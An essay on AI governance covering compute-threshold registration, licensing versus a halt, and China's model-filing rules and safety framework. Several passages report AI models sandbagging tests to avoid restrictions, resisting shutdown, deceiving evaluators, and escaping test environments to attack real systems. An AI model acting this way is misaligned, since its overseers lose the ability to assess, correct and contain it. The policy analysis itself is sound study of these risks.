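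The incident also weakens Howard's claim that developing a model can't be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it. He could reply that testing a model counts as using it, but then regulating use would mean regulating some of what happens inside the laboratory, which is much of what he wanted to avoid.

Licensing needs a standard for deciding who gets a licence, and Guha and colleagues doubt that a good one exists. Car regulators can base crash tests on the accidents that cars have, but a general-purpose model has no single task, and its developer may not know most of its eventual uses. Frequent updates also make it unclear when a developer must apply again.

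Supporters of a halt share McKernon and colleagues' view that safety testing is immature, but conclude that nobody should build the most advanced systems yet. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group, published a draft international agreement for such a halt in November 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit that Osprey exceeds 35 times over. Members would track AI chips and forbid research that brings superintelligence closer. Such a treaty would still need records of chips and training runs, but their purpose would be to enforce the ban.

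Howard agrees with the advocates of a halt that mild measures can't control who trains powerful models. He thinks effective control would require surveillance of all computers and the bombing of data centres, since volunteers could pool their gaming computers to train a powerful model. He would therefore give up on controlling development and regulate risky applications instead, for example by making companies disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. In the water company example, the authority would have a record of any AI in the control system, but not necessarily of Osprey.

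### A quarrel about order

The IDAIS signatories are closer to the supporters of licensing than their clauses on registration suggest. In the Oxford release, the Center for Human-Compatible AI quotes Russell as saying that developers who can't demonstrate safety "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." The Oxford statement demands proof of safety, and the Venice statement includes expert approval of safety cases. Both requirements amount to licensing, although the statements don't call them that.

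Much of the disagreement is therefore about what should come first. The Beijing statement uses the word "immediately" only for registration. The red lines still needed tests, and the global standards still needed institutions to agree on them. The argument Haggstrom quotes follows the same order, with registration now and the power to halt training later.

Registration is easier to introduce than licensing, so lawmakers may pass it sooner, and officials can learn from running a register. But it isn't a necessary first step, because a licensing authority would get a list of developers from their applications. Supporters of a halt think there may not be time to start with a register. A government that spends three years on a register and three more on a licensing law has no power to stop a dangerous training run in the fourth year.

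### Catastrophe and trust

The two groups of critics disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is, and therefore about how much time there is. The Oxford signatories believed that AI might threaten humanity's existence within decades. Howard cites a forecast of a less than 1% chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043. LeCun called the debate on existential risk "very premature" as long as no system could learn as well as a cat. The break-ins of 2026 make it harder to call worries about autonomous cyberattacks premature, but they were far from a catastrophe and don't settle how likely one is.

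The critics also disagree about how far they can trust governments with information and power. Suppose that a licensing system would halve the chance of a catastrophe, but might also let a government or a few companies seize lasting control, which would be half as bad. If *p* is the chance of catastrophe without licensing and *a* is the chance of such an abuse with it, licensing is worthwhile when

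½ × *p* > ½ × *a*, or simply *p* > *a*.

Someone who puts *p* at 10% should support licensing if they put *a* at 2%, but oppose it if they put *a* at 20%. A bare register would prevent less and be harder to abuse, so both sides of the comparison would be smaller, but the answer would still depend on the same two judgements.

More powerful AI won't necessarily make the critics agree, because it could raise both numbers. Howard's argument is mainly about a future in which AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, where he most fears whoever has been given control of it. If AI doesn't become that powerful, he thinks unnecessary regulation would be a shame but people could live with it.

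## Whether a threshold can pick out the right models

A government that wants to carry out the Oxford or Beijing clause has to choose its own number or test, because the signatories gave none. Its choice determines which developers must register and how early.

### Counting the operations

A language model learns by predicting the next token, over and over. For each token, the chips multiply by the model's parameters and add up the results, which takes about two operations per parameter. They then work backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. So

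training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

*Estimation*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, applies this rule when a developer has published both figures. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, such as Larkfield's imaginary Osprey, only those active parameters count. With Osprey's 200 billion active parameters and 29 trillion tokens, the rule gives 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2.9 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as the earlier calculation from its chips.

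Outsiders who lack these figures can calculate a model's training computation from the chips used, but they often have to estimate what share of their top speed the chips reach in practice, typically 30–50%. If the hardware is also unpublished, Epoch AI guesses from the model's test scores. On models whose computation was known, these guesses were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, was trained with 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but Epoch AI's guess was 1.5 × 10²⁵, which would wrongly place it above a 10²⁵ threshold.

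### A model between two lines

Suppose Larkfield plans a successor to Osprey called Heron, with 500 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens. That takes

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

European Union law sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and an American executive order, which President Trump later revoked, set one of 10²⁶. Heron is above the first and just below the second. Larkfield then adds reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. If this adds 20% more computation, the total is 1.08 × 10²⁶, above both thresholds.

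With 40,000 chips of the kind that trained Osprey, all running at the same rate throughout, the work would go like this:

| Day | Total so far | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10²⁵ FLOP | Heron crosses the European line |
| 66 | 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | The main training run ends and reinforcement learning begins |
| 73 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Heron crosses the former American line |
| 79 | 1.08 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Training ends |

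*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes the requirements attached to each threshold. Above the European threshold, Larkfield has to notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Above the American threshold, Larkfield would have had to tell the government about current and planned training, describe how it protected the model's parameters, and share the results of its safety tests.

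Larkfield would know about the first crossing before training began, because companies plan runs of this size carefully. The second is harder to foresee, because a developer may continue reinforcement learning for as long as the model improves. Larkfield could therefore decide on day 70 to cross a threshold it had meant to stay under.

People also disagree about whether reinforcement learning should count. The preamble to the European law includes all computation meant to improve a model before release, even that used to generate artificial training text. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, which would leave Heron at 9 × 10²⁵. They argue that the known relationship between computation and performance concerns the main run, that later training adds little computation (usually about 1%, and at most 14% in the cases they knew of, apart from one small robotics model), and that nobody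 wants to recalculate the total for every retrained version. The third argument is a good one, but the second doesn't fit Heron's 20%, and Heim and Koessler acknowledge that changes made after the main run can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training computation would.

Small errors also matter when a model is this close to the threshold. McKernon and colleagues would let a register entry misstate computation by up to 10%. If the same tolerance applied to the threshold, Larkfield could report Heron's computation as 9.7 × 10²⁵ and keep the model off the register.

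### How many models each line covers

Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 entries, and Epoch AI couldn't rule out another 22 models. Only two of the 33, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10²⁶, and Epoch AI calls the Claude Opus 4 figure speculative. Eight have no estimate, but Epoch AI included them because they performed well and their developers had enough chips.

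*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how these numbers would grow. The table gives its median forecasts for the total number of models released by the end of each year, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| By the end of | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Above 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 (0–0) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
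| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

Kumar and Manning started by estimating the total computing power that companies would use for AI. One earlier analysis put its growth at 3.4 times a year, while the trend in past training runs suggested 6.3 times. They gave the first figure three times the weight of the second, for an average of about 4.1. They assumed that 40% of this computing power would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Then they divided the training share among large and small models in roughly the proportions of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, runs at least a tenth the size of the largest used about 90% of the computing power for training. They repeated the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions to get the ranges.

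The method reproduces the counts for 2020 to 2023, but this is a weak test because Kumar and Manning fitted it to those same years. Its estimate for the end of 2024 is more impressive. It gives 23 models above 10²⁵, and Epoch AI's data has 24, though Kumar and Manning used the size of that year's largest model as an input.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) instead bases its forecast on investment in the largest training run, and projects about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027. That number would be about 10 if investment levels off and about 80 if it booms. The paper projects more than 200 models by 2030. The forecast of 30 is close to Kumar and Manning's 24 for the end of 2026, but both forecasts use Epoch AI's database, so they could share its errors.

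Models released since then provide only a partial check. The 33 models of mid-2025 are consistent with a forecast of 45 by the end of that year. The 10²⁶ threshold looks less certain. OpenAI had typically increased training computation about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT, but Epoch AI found that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, which it roughly estimates at 6.4 × 10²⁵. If both are right, GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, would not have needed registration under a 10²⁶ threshold.

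One of the inputs can be compared with newer data. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The analysis behind the 3.4 figure had the total stock of that computing power growing 2.25 times a year, with companies also using more of it for AI. So the slower of the two growth rates seems about right, and the faster one may have raised the forecasts somewhat.

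Outsiders mostly don't know how much computation was used to train the models of 2026. Epoch AI ranks GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol by their test scores, but can't easily infer training computation from those scores. It had already stopped doing so for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because their scores also reflect the computation spent on the answer. Even a direct estimate may be too rough. Epoch AI describes its "confident" estimates as accurate within a factor of three. For Heron's main run, the range would be 3 × 10²⁵ to 2.7 × 10²⁶, so an official could tell that it was above the European threshold but not whether it was above the American one. A duty to register would give officials the actual figure, provided developers told the truth.

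Either threshold seems manageable for a register. Even 306 entries by 2028 would make a small database, and no single country would hold them all. Kumar and Manning's worry that growing numbers could strain regulators applies more to the European duties, which require someone to read the tests and risk assessments. The Beijing wording would produce more entries than either forecast, because both forecasts leave out unannounced models and the signatories also wanted training runs registered.

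A government could also use a moving threshold that covers every new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest model so far. Kumar and Manning expect about 15 models a year to qualify, with no clear growth up to 2028. But Grok-3 took an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so its release would have set the threshold at 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A new model the size of Osprey would then be exempt, even though Grok-3's release would not have made it any less dangerous.

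### Why start with such a crude measure

Heim and Koessler call training computation "a very crude proxy" for risk. More training computation tends to make a model's predictions more accurate, more accurate models tend to have more abilities, and more abilities tend to bring more risk, but each of these links is loose.

Supporters of a training-compute threshold like it as a first filter for practical reasons. Developers can calculate a model's training compute cheaply and before training. A company that rents out chips can confirm how many hours a customer used without seeing the model's design. Cheating is also fairly hard, because training the same design with less computation produces a worse model, whereas a developer can make a powerful model do badly on a test. The threshold also spares small developers, because large training runs are expensive. By a rather optimistic estimate, renting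 the chips for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $7 million in 2024, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP cost ten times that.

Their general rule is that cruder measures should trigger lighter duties, which officials can drop if a model turns out to be harmless. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes the same view and warns against basing high-stakes decisions directly on computation. Registration is about as light as a duty can be. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) uses it as an example of a rule where a threshold based on computation or cost has little downside and the government learns much more about who is building what.

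Computation is a reasonable basis for giving governments the "visibility" of Heron described in the Beijing clause, but a poor basis for the "levers" that would stop Heron's distribution. A figure of 1.08 × 10²⁶ FLOP is no evidence that the model has done or could do anything wrong.

Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, is much more sceptical. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argues that the relationship between computation and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that people overestimate how well they can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Cohere For AI's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer based on her essay, suggests thresholds that change over time and clearer rules for counting FLOP.

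Heim and Koessler reply that she overlooks how modest the threshold's role is. That is a good answer for harmless models above the threshold, because later tests can clear them, but it doesn't help with dangerous models below it. If officials use the register to decide what to test, they will never test those models, so the register's usefulness depends on how few dangerous models the threshold misses.

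### How dangerous models could stay below the line

Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation. Suppose that each year a given level of ability takes a third of the computation it took the year before. A model as able as Osprey would need 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP this year, 1.2 × 10²⁵ next year and 3.9 × 10²⁴ the year after, by which time it would be well under the European line. (The rate is invented, but the direction isn't in dispute. Heim and Koessler expect it too.)

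Two articles on the news site Transformer show how the evidence has shifted. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, which treats GPT-4 as a current model, says that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most computation. *Where have the really big AI models gone?* later reported that Grok 4 was trained on more data than any other model but was not markedly better than smaller ones like GPT-5. Some observers suspected that xAI, Grok 4's developer, lacked its competitors' improvements in training methods.

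Distillation is another way to stay below the threshold. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, by the American law firm Fenwick, warns that a developer could use it to produce a smaller student model that is nearly as capable as its teacher but took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Suppose Larkfield trains a model with 40 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens, 5 trillion of which were generated by Osprey. The training takes 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Generating those 5 trillion tokens takes two operations per active parameter of Osprey for each token, or another 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Even if the law counts both, the total is 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the student doesn't have to be registered.

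A model can also gain ability after training if its users spend more computation on each task. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that training thresholds don't capture this at all. Imagine a test network that Osprey can break into on one attempt in twenty. If it makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%.

The model and its register entry are the same, but its break-in attempts have gone from unreliable to nearly certain to succeed. This kind of use is also growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while overall computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

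*Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, from the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that thresholds add to developers' already strong incentives to use less computation. That is plausible for rules with expensive duties. But Larkfield seems unlikely to redesign Heron just to avoid filling in a form, unless it expected the form to lead to something worse.

It still makes sense to examine the largest training runs, because applying the efficient methods on a larger scale will probably produce even more capable models. But a fixed computation threshold quickly goes out of date. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described 10²⁶ operations as above the frontier in March 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 had passed that number the month before.

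### Testing for the danger itself

A capability threshold avoids these problems in principle. A model with a dangerous ability must be registered whether its training took 10²⁴ or 10²⁶ FLOP, and whichever model it was distilled from. So must a later version that acquires the ability.

Heim and Koessler nevertheless exclude capability tests as a first filter, because the tests require a trained model and are much harder to do well than calculating training compute. If registration depended on capability alone, officials would also not learn about training while it was still under way.

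The result depends on how hard the testers try. If a model meets the threshold by breaking into that test network at least half the time, Osprey is well below it with one attempt and just above it with 14. Heim and Koessler therefore want testers to use retraining and other improvements to bring out a model's full capabilities. That is expensive, and a malicious actor with a lot of chips may still try harder than the testers did.

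Tests also cover only the dangers that someone thought of. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which argues for being able to pause AI development, rejects tests as the main threshold for this reason. It prefers computation, which is an indirect measure but can be measured.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. If it has learned that doing well at hacking leads to restrictions, it may do badly on purpose, and its low score would then be of little use in judging what it can do elsewhere. The fifth red line in the Beijing statement forbids such deception, but a model that had crossed that line could avoid registration if the register relied only on tests.

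### What "compute or capability" gains

If passing either threshold is enough, the Beijing wording handles both hard cases. Larkfield would register Heron before training because of its size, and its competitor would register the smaller Kestrel once tests revealed dangerous laboratory skills. A model that hides its abilities from testers would still be on the register if it was large enough. European law similarly lets officials classify a model as high-impact using indicators and benchmarks as well as computation.

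The wording doesn't make clear who has to test Kestrel. If every developer must test every model to decide whether to register it, the burden falls on the students and small companies that a compute threshold is supposed to spare. A government could make testing compulsory above a lower line, such as 10²⁴ FLOP. That would have required many more developers to run tests. In Epoch AI's data, 19 models were above 10²⁴ FLOP at the end of 2023 and only 4 were above 10²⁵. Under either rule, a small, dangerous model that hides its danger well could still go unregistered.

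The wording also doesn't specify who would change the thresholds. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that regulators be able to revise them quickly. According to Heim and Koessler, more efficient training is a reason to lower a threshold, and evidence that models of a certain size are harmless is a reason to raise it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) notes that Chinese scholars have also proposed compute thresholds, so countries might be able to agree on a starting threshold. Keeping it the same across countries would be harder, since Arland might halve its threshold after an accident with a small model while Boravia waited for more evidence.

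## How the Chinese government responded

The organisers reported enthusiasm among Chinese officials in March 2024, but it may not have been about registration. According to IDAIS, the scientists presented "the red lines proposal" and discussed existential risks, and its account doesn't mention the registration clause. The organisers also have reason to describe the reception as warm. Senior officials received the Shanghai statement in July 2025 as well, but IDAIS doesn't report how they reacted.

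An initiative from February 2025 is better evidence that people in China read the clause. That month, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in Paris as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, and CnAISDA presented the initiative there. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reprints the text. In one passage, CnAISDA calls for the international community to keep abreast of the most advanced AI systems and to be able "to curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". The Beijing signatories had wanted visibility into the most advanced AI and the means to stem "distribution and operation of dangerous models". The Chinese version of the initiative is even closer to their wording, since it uses 分发 ("distribution") where the English has "proliferation".

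This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because Xue Lan and Andrew Yao, who head the two institutes that hosted the launch, had both signed the Beijing statement. But the initiative keeps the registration clause's two aims and omits registration itself. It also gives the task to the international community, whereas the Beijing statement gave it to each government. And since CnAISDA is not a government department, the passage is not an official acknowledgement.

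Shared vocabulary is weaker evidence. According to Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Premier Li Qiang spoke at Davos in January 2024 about red lines that AI must not cross. He spoke two months before the scientists drew up their list of red lines in Beijing, but after the Oxford statement had used the term.

### What China already had

China had a filing system before the IDAIS scientists first met. The government regulated recommendation algorithms in 2021, deepfakes and other synthetic media in 2022, and generative AI in July 2023, so none of these rules can be a response to their statements.

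Algorithm filing is the older and less demanding procedure. It applies to companies whose algorithms could sway public opinion or mobilise people, for example by choosing what appears in a news feed. Within ten working days of launching a service, the company tells the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, what type of algorithm it uses and for what purpose, and submits its own safety assessment. The CAC publishes a summary.

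Generative AI services need a security assessment before launch as well. Suppose Larkfield were a Chinese company and wanted to offer Osprey to the mainland public as a chatbot. The process would go roughly like this:

1. Larkfield trains Osprey without filing anything, because the duty begins only when it plans to serve the public.
2. It checks the model and the training data against a security standard from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. One check takes at least 4,000 samples of the data, and 96% must be acceptable. In a sample of 4,000, Larkfield can have at most 160 bad ones.
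3. It sends its assessment and other documents to the CAC's provincial office, which reviews them and passes them to the national office.
4. If the CAC accepts the filing, it adds Osprey to a public list, and Larkfield can launch the chatbot.
5. After the launch, Larkfield has to police content, protect users and label what Osprey generates.

The public entry is short. The one for ERNIE Bot, made by the Chinese company Baidu, gives a location, the model's name, the company, a filing number and a date in August 2023. After the break-in at the water company, the police could use such an entry to find out who made Osprey, but not how large it is or how good it is at hacking. The regulator presumably knows more from the documents it received.

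A company that builds an app on a filed model without changing the model needs only a simpler registration (登记, *dengji*) with the local regulator. If it fine-tunes the model and offers its own version to the public, it has to file that version separately.

By the spring of 2024, companies had filed at least 117 generative AI products and more than 900 synthetic-media algorithms, according to Concordia AI. The list has grown quickly since. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity and Industrial Application Scale* (2026) counts more than 200 filed models in the capital in January 2026, and its breakdown adds up to 201. The city says this is 30% of the national total, which implies about 670 filed models nationwide (201 ÷ 0.30). Companies in Beijing had also registered 147 applications. Models and applications together made up 35%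 of the national figure, which implies about 990 entries nationwide ((201 + 147) ÷ 0.35), including about 320 registered applications. These national estimates are rough because the percentages are rounded.

Of Beijing's 201 filed models, 109 are fine-tuned versions of other models on the list. Chinese practice is therefore closer to the Oxford wording, which covered derivatives, than to the wording the scientists agreed on in Beijing. The number of filings stays manageable because someone who runs a copy of a model privately doesn't have to file.

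The CAC also pursues companies that don't file. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a legal review of 2025, describes a national campaign against AI misuse whose first stage targeted unfiled models, among other things. The Shanghai regulator had 15 large platforms, including Xiaohongshu and Bilibili, remove unfiled AI products and advertisements for them. By June 2025, platforms there had removed more than 820,000 items and 2,700 AI agents for various violations. McKernon and colleagues wanted customers to check whether a model was registered, but the Shanghai regulator relies more on the platforms where people find these products.

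Regulators can also delay a launch. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, which draws on Reuters, reports that Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months in 2023 while the CAC finished its rules. China's list is therefore backed by the kind of enforcement powers the Beijing signatories wanted, although regulators have mostly used these powers against forbidden content and missing paperwork.

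(The Beijing Algorithm Registration Center, which opened in July 2024, is not part of this system, despite its name. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Launches First Algorithm Registration Center, Strengthening AI and Data Regulation* describes a local service, set up with Huawei, that handles property rights in algorithms and data and helps companies prepare their filings.)

### Services instead of training runs

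| | Registration in the Beijing statement | Filing in China |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model or training run above a compute or capability threshold | A generative AI service for the mainland public |
| Timing | Not stated, but training runs need entries too | Before public launch |
| Main aim | To see the most advanced AI and stop dangerous models | To control content and protect social stability |
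| Powerful model for internal use | Needs an entry | Needs no filing |
| Small model for public use | Needs no entry | Needs a filing |

Suppose Larkfield keeps Osprey for its own engineers, while a small firm trains a homework helper with one billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Training the helper takes 6 × 10⁹ × 10¹¹ = 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than one fifty-thousandth of Osprey's computation. If the firm puts the helper online for schoolchildren, Chinese law requires a filing for it but not for Osprey. The Beijing statement would require Osprey to be registered, but the helper only if it turned out to be dangerous.

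The rules reflect what Chinese leaders worry about most. Chan lists deepfakes of political leaders, "wrong" answers about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, emotional dependence on chatbots, harm to children, and unrest that might threaten the Communist Party. TC260's February 2024 security standard mentions deception, self-replication, and help with cyberattacks or biological weapons as long-term risks, but Concordia AI found no concrete measures against them.

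Chinese regulators can review how a company trained its model after the fact. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that the generative AI rules cover how training data is handled and labelled, and that regulators may inspect the data and the algorithms. But these duties apply to companies as providers of a public service, so they don't cover Osprey if Larkfield offers no such service.

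Zhao also thinks that just publishing a model's parameters may not clearly count as serving the public. This could be a serious gap, since Chinese developers release many of their best models with open weights. In August 2026, researchers reported that one such model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got around the restrictions of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute.

Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI and signed the Shanghai statement, has described the Chinese system more favourably. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, summarises remarks in which he complained that dumplings had more safety rules than AI. He recommended "pre-deployment registration and licensing", which he said China was already implementing for all generative AI models.

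Tse is right about the timing, and "licensing" is fair because the company needs the regulator to accept its filing before it can launch. "All" is an overstatement, since models for internal use fall outside the rules and open-weight releases may too. Chan's phrase, "most new public-facing AI models", is more accurate. Tse's example shows that a large AI industry can operate under compulsory registration before launch, which supports the scientists' proposal. It doesn't show that China has adopted the proposal, because the Chinese government can still be unaware of a very large training run.

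### Signatories with access to the government

If the scientists influenced Chinese policy, they most likely did so through signatories who already advised the government. One of them, Xue Lan, is an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. He chaired the advisory body to the science ministry that published ethical norms for AI in 2021, including the principle that AI must always remain under human control. That principle was therefore in official documents two years before the Oxford meeting.

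Xue also led the drafting of a July 2024 paper by several Chinese institutions that called AI safety a global public good. IDAIS used the same phrase in the title of its Venice statement two months later, so some ideas may have passed from Chinese policy circles into the statements.

Yao is China's only Turing Award winner, and Xi Jinping praised his scientific work in a public letter in 2024. At that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, Yao compared advanced AI to a new species and warned that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

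Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, introduced CnAISDA to foreign readers in a newspaper article, where she also disagreed with her fellow signatory Bengio about open-source models. She conceded that they may be easier to misuse, but argued that their openness helps people find problems. She did not sign the Oxford statement, whose registration clause covers open-source copies.

CnAISDA gives these signatories an official-sounding platform, but little else so far. Singer and colleagues interviewed dozens of people and found that it mainly represents China abroad and advises the government. As of June 2025 it had no visible staff or budget of its own and did not test models, although some member institutions did. Britain's institute, by comparison, started with £50 million a year and had more than 100 staff. Fu says the government supports CnAISDA, but it is unclear which department does.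 Its name is a compromise, with "safety" first in English and "development" first in Chinese. CnAISDA could pass the signatories' arguments to officials, but it couldn't run a register.

Two Shanghai signatories, Wei Kai and Hu Naying of the state research institute CAICT, also hold posts in the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which works under the industry ministry's guidance. Before they signed, the alliance had published safety commitments from 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. These commitments are voluntary, and Singer and colleagues treat them as a domestic version of the voluntary promises that companies made in Seoul.

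Proposals for an AI law came closer to what the scientists wanted. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law in August 2023 and revised it in April 2024. A group led by the law professor Zhang Linghan published another draft in March 2024. According to Concordia AI, these drafts included licences for models with certain risky profiles and special oversight of foundation models (large general-purpose models) above an unspecified size.

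These drafts are hard to credit to IDAIS, because the Academy's first version came out two months before the Oxford meeting and Zhang did not sign any of the first four statements. Her draft reached officials at a meeting attended by the CAC, the foreign and science ministries and the legislature's law-drafting commission. But when the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, it added only one article on AI, which supports its development and emphasises ethics and risk monitoring.

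### The Action Plan and the Framework

The World AI Conference in Shanghai issued the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) on 26 July 2025, the day after the IDAIS meeting in the same city ended. One day was probably too short for either text to influence the other. One of the plan's 13 points is mainly about safety and calls for risk tests, different rules for different levels of risk, shared information about threats, and ways to trace AI services. Another promotes open-source AI. The plan has no clause on registering models or training runs, and it doesn't discuss AI escaping human control. It is a non-binding appeal to governments, companies and others.

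TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is more technical and deals with loss of control at much greater length. It is the third edition of a catalogue of AI risks and countermeasures, which the committee wrote under the CAC's guidance, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The first edition, from September 2024, already left open the possibility that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that concern about loss of control and the misuse of open-source models had grown by the second edition.

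The third edition treats some of these dangers as current. Its preface says that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and warns that its development might outpace humans' ability to control it. The catalogue of risks includes models taking resources without permission, deceiving evaluators, hiding their abilities or carrying out cyberattacks on their own. One passage describes models that resisted being shut down, and others that broke out of a test environment and attacked real systems to improve their scores. The third edition covers at least four of the scientists' five red lines, but as risks to manage rather than prohibitions.

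The Framework calls innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务) in the same paragraph that promises research into common rules for catastrophic risks. It also lists foreign export controls that cut off chip supplies as a safety risk.

TC260 proposes to grade risks by where people use the AI, how widely they use it, and how intelligent it is. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* reports that there are five grades, with detailed rules to follow for each industry. The first two criteria suit a system that regulates services, but the level of intelligence could become a capability threshold if the CAC wanted one.

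Zhao notes that the Framework also asks developers to validate safety while they train a model, but gives independent evaluators no enforceable right to stay and watch. Li Yangchun, of a state research institute for cyberspace, says in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that companies are meant to assess themselves, third parties to verify the results, and regulators to carry out spot checks. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, from the CAC's technical centre, says that China still lacks adequate routine testing for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components, and weak safeguards.

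The Framework is guidance, so it can't by itself oblige anyone to register a training run. Companies may still find it unwise to ignore. In 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng explains that regulators can use it as a standard for judging companies.

The generative AI rules, the Cybersecurity Law and the incident-reporting rules of September 2025 do bind companies. The incident-reporting rules give most network operators four hours to report a serious incident to the provincial regulator. The Venice signatories had also asked for incident reporting, but no documented evidence links the Chinese rules to their statement, so the rules count as a parallel measure rather than a response to it.

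Other duties were still in draft when these sources described them. In August 2025 the industry ministry and other departments consulted on ethics reviews for AI research. Some projects, including work on highly autonomous decision systems, would need a second review by experts. This duty would begin well before a public launch, but it would depend on the research subject rather than the size of the training run.

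Rules for AI agents are developing faster. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry named "operational loss of control" as a risk, and told developers to improve how they detect and block improper behaviour by agents. The government has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. According to OhmyNews, the Framework recommends giving every agent its own identity and limited permissions, and withdrawing its credentials when it is taken out of service. If the mandatory standard included these measures, China could have something like a register of agents.

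### Is Beijing moving towards the scientists?

The case that Beijing is willing rests largely on what its leaders have said. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects such remarks. Its publisher, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants an international halt, so it has a reason to look for willingness in Beijing. In July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", and he called for technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The Politburo, the party's top leadership, had asked for nearly the same three things in April 2025, and the Framework repeats them.

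Singer and colleagues suggest that the people behind CnAISDA may have influenced the leadership's thinking. This is plausible, since the concerns overlap and these people have access to the leadership, but events offer another explanation. On 1 September 2026 the CAC official Wang Lihong called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. American models had recently done this. Two weeks later, in response to questions about warnings from the American AI industry, a foreign ministry spokesman urged stronger safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control" (ETV Bharat, *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks*, 2026).

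Chan sees only "limited signs" of a change. He believes Chinese companies and officials see runaway self-improvement as still far off, partly because China is short of computing power. They want to catch up with the United States, and the government has been pushing AI into every industry since early 2026. Singer and colleagues suspect that Beijing backed CnAISDA mostly to have a place in international discussions.

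Some of the alarm in Beijing is about American AI. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger China's critical infrastructure. That worry is a reason to want better defences, and perhaps a channel with Washington for handling incidents, but not necessarily a list of Chinese companies' training runs.

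The sceptical reading fits the binding law better, because the duty to file still begins when a service is offered to the public, as it did before the Oxford meeting. The speeches and guidance have changed much more than the law. The mandatory standard for agents could show whether the law will change too, particularly if it applies to agents still in training or testing, like those that broke into Medicare and Hugging Face.

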